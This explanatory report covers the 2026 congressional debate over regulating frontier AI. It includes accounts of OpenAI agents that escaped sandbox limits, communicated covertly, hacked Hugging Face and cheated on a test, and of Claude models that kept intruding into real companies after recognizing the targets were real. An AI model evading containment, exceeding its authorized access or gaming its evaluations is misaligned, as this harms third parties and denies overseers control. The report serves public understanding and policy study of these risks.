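# The dispute in Congress over regulating AI risk, fall 2026

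## How Congress makes AI law, and what existed by September 2026

In the fall of 2026, the United States Congress argued over whether and how to regulate frontier models, the most advanced AI models of their time, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. The debate also concerned catastrophic risk, meaning mass harm from causes such as AI help with biological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, or the loss of human control over an AI system. No federal statute dealt with that risk in general. Members of both parties had written bills, and much of the attention went to an unpublished Senate draft that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported on September 16 that most members would leave Washington that week and stay away until after the November election.

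### The two chambers and their leaders

Republicans controlled the White House and held narrow majorities in the Senate and the House of Representatives. They had 53 of the 100 Senate seats, according to ABC News' *Control of Congress is up for grabs on Election Day* (2026); 45 Democrats and two independents who caucused with them held the other 47. In the House, Republicans had 218 of the 435 seats, and one independent, Kevin Kiley of California, generally supported the Republican Speaker. The Clerk of the House's *Find Your Representative* page showed 212 Democrats and four vacancies in early August, and by late October ABC News counted 214 Democrats and two vacancies.

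Thune, of South Dakota, was the Senate majority leader, who normally proposes which bills the chamber takes up. Cruz, of Texas, chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, which had handled the main AI bill of the previous Congress. Klobuchar, of Minnesota, was the Democrat in the talks and had been Thune's partner on that bill. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee (its "ranking member"), had given feedback on the draft but was not part of the negotiations in mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

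Mike Johnson of Louisiana was Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries of New York led the House Democratic minority. Chuck Schumer, also of New York, led the Senate Democrats. He had been majority leader in 2023 and 2024, when the Senate made its first serious attempt at AI legislation.

### From introduction to signature

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, and the bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which it is introduced. The Congress sitting in September 2026 ends in early January 2027, and any AI bill unfinished by then has to start over. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide from Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes the steps after a bill is introduced.

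The Senate normally refers a new bill to the committee responsible for its main subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can consider, and the chair decides which ones to take up. To advance a bill, the chair holds a markup, a meeting where committee members propose and vote on amendments and sometimes replace the whole text. The committee does not have to hold a hearing before the markup. If a majority then votes to report the bill, the full Senate can consider it, though many reported bills never reach the floor.

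In September Cruz told Roll Call that his committee was "working hard" on a possible AI markup, and that the question was whether there would be bipartisan agreement. The Republicans could not have passed a bill in the Senate by themselves, although they could have reported one from the committee, since committee seats roughly follow the balance in the full chamber.

The Senate can move a bill quickly by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to take up the bill, or to pass it without a recorded vote, and the request is granted unless a senator objects. Senators often tell their leader in advance that they would object, which is called placing a hold, and the leader then usually does not make the request.

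The slow way begins with a motion to proceed to the bill. Senators can debate that motion, and then the bill, for as long as they like, because no Senate rule lets a simple majority cut off debate on ordinary legislation. Using this freedom to delay or prevent a vote is called a filibuster. To end one, at least 16 senators sign a cloture motion, the Senate waits two days of session, and three-fifths of the senators, usually 60, must then vote to limit debate. This sixty-vote threshold applies only to ending debate, and passing the bill afterwards takes a simple majority. Republicans held 53 seats, so even if they all voted for cloture, Thune needed seven votes from outside his party. An opponent could also make him go through the process twice, once on the motion to proceed and once on the bill, and each round takes days.

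A united majority can move quickly in the House. Its leaders bring most bills to the floor under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds vote of those voting. For contested bills they use the Rules Committee, where the majority has nine seats to the minority's four. The committee writes a special rule setting the terms for debate and amendment, and a simple majority can then adopt the rule and pass the bill. In practice, the Speaker's party therefore decides what the House votes on. An AI bill could win sixty votes in the Senate and still never get a House vote if Speaker Johnson chose not to schedule one.

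Both chambers must pass identical text, which they reach either by sending amendments back and forth or by appointing a conference committee to write a compromise. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Overrides are rare, so Congress usually has to satisfy the president before it passes a bill. President Donald Trump's stated opposition to new restrictions on AI companies therefore mattered while AI bills were still in Congress.

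Lawmakers with a proposal that could not pass alone look for a legislative vehicle, a bill that seems able to pass and to which they can attach it. Most Senate amendments do not have to concern the same subject as the bill they amend, and the House can waive its stricter requirement through a special rule. Lawmakers often use the annual defense authorization bill. AI law has tended to pass this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that members had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017 and that Congress had enacted fewer than 30 by May 2025. Nearly half of those enacted were AI provisions in defense or spending legislation.

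The last chance for a bill comes in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Members who have lost or are retiring can still vote, the old majorities still run both chambers, and bills introduced over the past two years can still pass. The session also tends to be crowded. ABC News' *Congress returns for crowded lame-duck session* (2026) reported that when members returned on November 9, 2026, they had to deal with government funding, a farm bill, the foreign surveillance law known as FISA and the defense bill. That agenda leaves little floor time for a new AI bill, although AI provisions could be attached to a few of the bills already on it.

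### Where the frontier begins

A law regulating "frontier models" needs a precise threshold for which models count, and in 2026 there was no agreed one. Each proposal set its own, and the thresholds did not all measure the same thing.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, identifies "covered frontier models" by their hacking ability. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence agency, then determines which models cross the threshold. A House draft from the same month used the developer's size instead. The law firm Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* describes the draft's "large frontier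 developers" as those with more than $500 million in revenue.

Each threshold has an obvious weakness. Revenue can be checked, but it is a poor measure of what a company's model can do. The cyber test measures the model itself, but it covers only one kind of danger. A model could in principle be unremarkable at breaking into networks and still seriously help someone make a pathogen. The test's threshold is also classified, so outsiders don't know what it is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objected in October that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake.

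### Voluntary testing and a few hard powers

Most federal oversight of frontier models depended on the companies' consent. The main oversight body was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a group of AI safety and security researchers within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

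Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can test capabilities the safeguards would otherwise block. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. This is more access than an outsider would normally get, but it has legal limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observed that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the results or include every frontier company.

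Executive Order 14409 added a second voluntary arrangement. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The Congressional Research Service noted that the government may learn nothing about a model if a major developer declines to take part.

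The agencies had until August 1 to work out the details. In late July the review process, the meaning of "frontier model" and whether the scheme would be truly voluntary were still unsettled (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). On August 3 a White House official said that the administration had finalized the tests, but did not say what metrics the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the framework was still not public. Most people following the debate in Congress over whether voluntary testing was enough therefore could not read the terms of the testing.

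The government did have some enforceable powers. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration used export controls to instruct Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic responded by disabling both for every user (AsiaOne, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026; DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). Computer crime law applied too, and Trump's order directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into systems.

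An export control can take a model away from its users, and a prosecutor can act after a break-in, but neither power requires developers to test models before release, plan for catastrophic risk or let outsiders check their work. In its July paper on the order, the Congressional Research Service said Congress could either keep the voluntary approach or require testing of some models before release. States had meanwhile begun to pass their own AI laws, which started a separate fight over whether federal law should override them.

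### What Congress had tried before

In the Senate's first large effort, Schumer and a bipartisan working group held nine private "AI Insight Forums" in 2023, where senators heard from executives, academics and civil society groups. In May 2024 the group published a roadmap listing areas where it saw consensus, from support for innovation to safeguards against AI risks. The group left legislation to the committees.

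Two advocates, Hickok and Rotenberg, objected to the closed-door format at the time and still blamed it three years later. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they wrote that neither the press nor the public could watch the forums or assess the claims executives made there. They also thought the roadmap stressed new funding and offered little on guardrails. Schumer said the bills then stalled because Republicans had walked away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg do not really refute this, but they argue that secrecy contributed, because a public that had not followed the discussion had little reason to press for a vote. Their argument is plausible but hard to test.

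The House began later than the Senate but published more. In February 2024, its leaders set up a bipartisan task force of 24 members, which held hearings and roundtables and reported that December with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The report favored regulating AI sector by sector and advised Congress to check whether AI had really created each problem or whether existing law already covered it. The House task force and the Senate forums both produced advice but no statute.

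The attempt that matters most for 2026 was S. 3312, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. Thune introduced it on November 15, 2023, with Klobuchar and six other senators, three from each party. Inside Global Tech's *Bipartisan group of senators introduce new AI transparency legislation* (2023) described it as one of the first bills with specific text for regulating AI testing and use across industries.

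S. 3312 sorted AI systems by what people use them for. The original text, in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024), defines a "high-impact" system as one built to make decisions about a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare or insurance. A "critical-impact" system is one used in collecting biometric data without consent, in running critical infrastructure or in criminal justice. Both definitions also require a significant risk to constitutional rights or safety. The committee later replaced the whole text, so the final wording may differ, but the summary that Senator John Thune's office published after the committee vote, *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024), still includes both categories.

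According to that summary, large internet platforms would have had to tell users when they were seeing AI-generated content. Companies deploying high-impact systems would have had to send transparency reports to the Commerce Department. Those deploying critical-impact systems would have had to carry out detailed risk assessments and certify that they met federal testing standards.

The certification scheme was designed to move slowly. The Commerce Department would first have sent Congress and an advisory committee of industry stakeholders a five-year plan, which had to include a process for judging whether standards were necessary. The department could have prescribed standards only after sending the plan and taking public comment, and it could have granted exemptions. Companies would have certified their own compliance. A company that discovered it was not complying would have had to notify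 the department immediately with a plan to fix the problem, and the department could then have ordered further steps.

Very little of this addresses catastrophic risk from frontier models. The certification duties applied to whoever deployed a system, so a company could have trained the most capable model in the world and had no certification duties until someone deployed it in, for example, a power grid. The part of the bill closest to the concerns of 2026 was an instruction to NIST to support standard methods for detecting "emergent properties" in AI systems, meaning behavior that nobody had planned for.

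Thune's office announced on July 31, 2024, that the committee had approved the bill. Thune, then in the minority, urged Schumer to bring it to the floor as soon as possible. Cantwell, the committee's chair, formally reported it on December 18 as the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024). That Congress ended about two weeks later, and the bill expired with it. By September 2026 Thune was majority leader, and aides told Roll Call that his new draft with Klobuchar built on the old bill.

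## What put Congress under pressure to act

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. An AI agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, running programs and using other software. Hugging Face had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own. Over the next two months, members of Congress who asked for action on AI mostly cited that announcement, a similar one from Anthropic, and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher.

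### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On July 21 OpenAI (2026) said that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model used only for research, had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards that normally make its models refuse such work, to measure the most they could do.

OpenAI published a much fuller account on August 26, tracing the trouble to May. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's agents work in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers, and that OpenAI had given many of them no internet access and no way to contact other agents. During training, agents found ways around both restrictions. They turned an internal software service into a message board and also used it to reach the internet. On July 4 they overloaded the service and it went down. When the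 security team rebuilt it, they wiped the message board as a side effect, without understanding what it had been. Another OpenAI team had noticed some of the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

The agents had a new message board by July 8. The hacking test contained 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Stuck agents began looking for answers on outside services, including Hugging Face. Over several days they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research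 cluster. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test.

OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. It also found that during the incident the models had used exposed login details to enter one account on each of four other services. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The known harm was stolen data and credentials, and extensive repair work at two companies.

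The agents kept attacking Hugging Face even though most of them already had the answer to their task, which they had obtained by cheating. Some had read about the test online and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answer, so they continued the attack in search of a proper solution. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and the extra hacking did not improve their scores. No person had told them to attack Hugging Face. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", but the intrusion continued.

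OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. The disclosure was the company's second in two days. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), on July 20 OpenAI had described pausing a different unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. On July 30 it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three cases in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. The earliest case was in April.

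Anthropic's circumstances differed from OpenAI's. Anthropic had asked each model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information, and had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that provided the test environment, so they did not have to break through any barrier to get out. They also did not work as a group.

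In the case with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company that shared a name with the fictional one and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last case, an internal research model broke into a company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

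Anthropic judged these cases to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means making a model reliably act as people intend. That is fair for the model that stopped, but harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which recognized in all four runs that the company was real and carried on each time. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. Anthropic conceded that this fell short of the behavior it wants. It later tested two newer models in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case. They took harmful actions substantially less often, but still at what Anthropic called "concerning rates", and only after stating that the environment was simulated.

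### The first letters and bills

On July 23, days after the OpenAI hack, House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

On August 10, a group of 19 House Democrats wrote to Speaker Johnson asking him to schedule open hearings immediately, with the chief executives of the largest AI companies testifying under oath (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They described the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which they wrote might be "the canary in the coal mine", and raised the prospect of AI putting millions of people out of work. Their account of Anthropic was slightly inaccurate. They wrote that its models had "left the testing environment", which suggests an escape like OpenAI's, but Anthropic and its partner had left the way out open. The difference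 matters for legislation because a rule about how companies configure their tests might have prevented the Anthropic cases but done little against agents that can find their own way out.

House Democrats sent letters to OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day. Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui led the letter to OpenAI, which had 29 signatures, while the one to Anthropic had 22, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The members asked how OpenAI had monitored its agents, whether any had evaded its safety controls, and what Anthropic had changed since its breaches. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's monitoring systems were switched off during some earlier tests, and Stanciuc wrote that lawmakers repeatedly raised that detail.

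Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner, wrote to the White House in August. They too cited the OpenAI incident, but much of their complaint was about the government. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026), they warned that "ad hoc, case-by-case regulation" would not deal with the risks, and that inconsistent policy toward American models could drive customers to foreign ones, including Chinese models. They asked the administration to explain its current policy within 30 days and to work with Congress on a statutory framework.

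State legislators also cited the incidents. In a joint statement on September 3, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026), the sponsors of some of the strictest state AI laws pointed to agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the AI industry. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Coxon predicted systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources, and said that some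 people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought the companies' safety work was too weak to withstand the competitive pressure on them, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers saw the danger but continued because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He did not think private companies should decide alone whether to continue.

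Coxon's warning gained much of its weight from a reply the next day by Evan Hubinger, who had stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science. Hubinger wrote on X that Coxon was correct and that people at the company sincerely thought AI might wipe out humanity. He put the chance of that at more than 10% within ten years. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with similar concerns that week (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

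Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, cited the warning on September 9 and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, used the resignation to argue again for requiring kill switches. OpenAI emailed congressional offices the same day, urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, published a post calling for mandatory national requirements. LaCasse collected these responses in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

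The warnings also drew attention to the bill that Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported on September 10 that Coxon had "jolted" some lawmakers awake and that the senators might introduce their bill the following week. LaCasse, relying on Gold's reporting, wrote that the resignation had largely motivated the bill, which seems too strong. The resignation may well explain the senators' hurry, but it probably did not prompt the bill. Gold described a bill already in progress two days after Coxon resigned, and Thune and Klobuchar had been partners on its predecessor since 2023.

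### The Hawley-Blumenthal letter

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would set up a federal program to test advanced AI systems. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on September 29, 2025, and it was referred to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, 2025). Almost a year later it had not reached the Senate floor.

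On September 15, 2026, Axios published parts of a letter in which the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote on it. Citing the summer's events, they wrote that recent "incidents of rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites and systems" had removed any lingering doubt that such agents could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure". They added that industry-led evaluations "are not enough" and that Congress could not put off legislation much longer.

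The letter is an example of how the incidents gave members of Congress new reasons to pursue existing proposals. Hawley and Blumenthal had wanted federal testing before any agent broke into Hugging Face, but the break-in gave them a concrete reason that they had lacked in 2025. Solender credited the staff warnings with reviving interest in two other bipartisan proposals, Lieu's kill-switch bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and a broader bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

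The events support much of what the senators wrote. OpenAI and Anthropic had been running the tests, and both took a long time to realize that their models were attacking outsiders. The word "swarms" fits only the OpenAI incident, since Anthropic's models acted separately. All of these break-ins happened during safety testing, with normal safeguards reduced or absent. The quoted passages do not mention that a federal program testing models in the same way would create the same danger unless the government contained the models better than the companies had. Hawley described a modest aim for the bill, telling Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

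The two senators based their appeal on hacking that had already happened, so a colleague could support their bill without accepting Coxon's prediction about human extinction. But the appeal did not lead to a quick vote. On the day the letter appeared, John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he did not see any AI solution close to a vote. Several Senate Republicans said that AI regulation had not come up in any depth at their weekly policy lunch that day.

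Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, made a similar appeal on the Senate floor that week. She cited the breaches and the AI industry's own warnings, and said Congress had "lost three years" on independent safety testing (Schlosser, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell warns of autonomous AI ‘swarms’*).

Outside groups followed on September 16 with a letter to Thune, Schumer and the rest of the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signers ranged from Public Citizen and Common Cause to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They cited the multi-agent incidents and the "whistleblower accounts" together as the reason to act, and asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits of AI models, and a federal floor that would leave states free to require more.

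### Hawley's investigation and the hearing

Hawley could also apply pressure without relying on his leaders. He chaired a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, and around September 10 he wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about its plans to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and asked for answers to 16 questions by October 1.

The subcommittee held a hearing on September 30. Hawley said he had invited Altman and that Altman had declined. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that Hawley wanted to make developers pay for damage their systems cause. "If you break it, you pay for it," Hawley said. Senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead. Hawley's call for new regulation put him at odds with much of his party and with the White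 House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Hawley's focus on liability addressed a legal problem raised by the incident. Hugging Face had reported a crime, but no person had intended one, and criminal hacking law generally requires intent. The day before the hearing, a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had filed a civil suit against OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It asked for an order to keep the company and its agents out of other people's systems, not for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. By October 1, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

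### Campaign money and public opinion

Well before July, political spending was putting pressure on members of Congress from both sides of the dispute. Much of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI-focused super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by late June, according to figures from the nonprofit OpenSecrets cited in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*.

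The largest network, Leading the Future, had raised more than $75 million and spent $23.5 million of it. Its main funders were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network opposes policies that it thinks "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States, and wants national rather than state standards. On the other side, committees affiliated with Public First had spent $16.6 million. Anthropic had announced in February that it was giving $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, which opposes freezing state AI laws without adequate federal safeguards.

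The two networks fought most visibly over Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who ran in the June 23 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Bores had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic spent more than $15 million on messages for and against him. An early advertisement against him claimed that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen started another super PAC, which spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores. By the eve of the vote, the spending seemed mainly to have made Bores better known.

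Molly White, a researcher and critic of the technology industry, argued that the spending was really aimed at other candidates. One new House member would hardly change federal AI law, she said, but the winning side could use the result to threaten anyone considering the opposite position. Her account would help explain why companies spent so much on a single primary. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, was less certain the money would work and called the spending "a real experiment".

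OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress directly in 2025, according to the campaign-finance group Issue One. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying, more than four times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI spent $1.02 million, nearly double what it had spent a year earlier.

By September, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules while its president helped fund Leading the Future, a network that had attacked a politician over a safety law. These positions are consistent if the objection is only to state laws, and Leading the Future says it wants national standards. But members of Congress had reason to wonder how strict a national standard OpenAI's leaders would accept.

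The evidence about voters is weaker. In June, before any of the disclosures, Michigan Public described Americans as increasingly uneasy about AI, but it cited no poll, and the worries it listed were mostly about jobs, energy bills and effects on society. Such unease could make it safer for a member of Congress to vote for AI regulation, but it does not show that voters wanted a law about frontier models in particular.

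### What the incidents showed and what the warnings predicted

By mid-September many people were treating the break-ins and the extinction warnings as one body of evidence, though the two support different claims. In their letter, the advocates went directly from the incidents and the whistleblowers to the conclusion that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks".

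The incidents showed that, by the summer of 2026, AI agents could break into real companies' systems without anyone directing them to those targets. OpenAI's agents also cooperated in ways the company had not allowed and got past controls meant to contain them. Both companies were slow to notice. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

These incidents were limited evidence. The companies had asked the models to hack something and had removed safeguards that their released products have. OpenAI's agents were looking for answers to a test, and Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Nobody has reported physical harm or lasting damage to a public service.

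Coxon and Hubinger were talking mostly about systems that nobody had built yet. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a personal estimate, and a break-in at Hugging Face can neither confirm nor refute it. But the incidents are evidence on one step in the argument, whether developers can keep control of their systems as the systems improve, and on that point they support the warnings. Hubinger's admission that his employer had no plan for aligning superintelligence may be more useful to a legislator than his probability, because he is in charge of that work and was describing its present state.

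Some people suspected the companies' motives. Fortune reported that skeptics saw warnings about AI threatening humanity as a way to make the products seem all-powerful, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst firm Constellation Research asked whether that disclosure reflected real worry or marketing. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", and he was leaving the industry when he gave it.

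The OpenAI incident is hard to explain as marketing. Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it publicly before it knew that OpenAI was involved, and OpenAI's admission led to a lawsuit and a Senate investigation of the company. Anthropic's account depends more on the company's own word, although Anthropic was arranging for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to review all the transcripts. Self-interest is a stronger reason for caution about the companies' requests to Congress than about their accounts of the incidents, because a large developer may gain from helping to write the rules it must follow.

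AI agents had already broken into other companies' computers, and members of Congress had to decide what to do about them, whatever they thought of the risk of extinction. Johnson called the fear of AI wiping out humanity overstated, and Trump called it a hoax.

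## Whether government should regulate AI risk at all

In mid-September, the leaders of the two parties in the House took opposite positions on whether Congress should pass an AI law at all. Nix (2026) reported on September 25, in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, that lawmakers were finding little agreement on what action to take. The disagreement only partly followed party lines. The Republican president thought a new law was unnecessary, while the Republican Senate majority leader was writing one.

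### The case for leaving it to the companies

On September 14, six days after Coxon resigned, Trump wrote a series of posts on Truth Social. In one, he called the claim that AI is going to take over the world "a Hoax", according to Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026). He described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!"

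Calling AI risk a "hoax" answers only part of the case for regulation. Someone can dismiss the prediction that AI will take over the world and still want a law about agents that break into other companies' computers, since agents had already done this.

Trump's point about existing powers is stronger. His administration had already used export controls against Anthropic in June. But the government can use such powers only against a problem it knows about. OpenAI's agents passed messages to each other for weeks without the company's leaders understanding it, and no president could have stepped in unless someone had required the company to investigate. A policy that depends on the president's judgment can also change with each new president.

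Trump also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want to be regulated (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). One possible reason is that a large developer can afford to comply with rules that would burden a smaller rival. Another follows from Coxon's account of the industry, in which each company keeps going because it expects a competitor to go faster. A rule binding all of them would let them slow down together. The same executive could have both reasons, so the companies' support for regulation is poor evidence for or against it.

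Johnson took the risk more seriously than Trump did. He said that AI needed to be developed safely but that the companies could ensure that themselves. "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down," he told reporters on September 15. "If they want to slow it down, they should."

Johnson could have pointed to some successes of voluntary action. Anthropic searched its test records for break-ins and published what it found, though no law required it to do either. OpenAI decided to halt training for several weeks to make internal changes, according to Gold's CNN article on federal AI oversight, *‘It feels like early COVID’*. But OpenAI had missed the problem for months. On September 29 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings well before the models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026) summarizes the report in *Trump's AI "constitution"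 crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Johnson's advice also assumes that a company can slow down if it wants to. Many people in the industry say it can't, at least not alone. More than 1,300 senior staff at the major technology companies signed an open letter asking for government tools to help slow the pace of development, and Gold reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI supported the letter. If a company that slows down loses its customers and researchers to one that doesn't, no company will choose to slow down, even if all of them want a slower pace. Self-regulation is therefore weakest at slowing development, though it may work well enough for precautions that cost little.

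Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who was about to retire, rejected Trump's "hoax" label but also wanted industry to go first. He told Roll Call that the companies needed "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate themselves and what would allow them to impose consequences on anyone who broke the rules. Congress could then codify some of the result. (The original Manhattan Project was a government program under an Army general, so the comparison is a little odd.)

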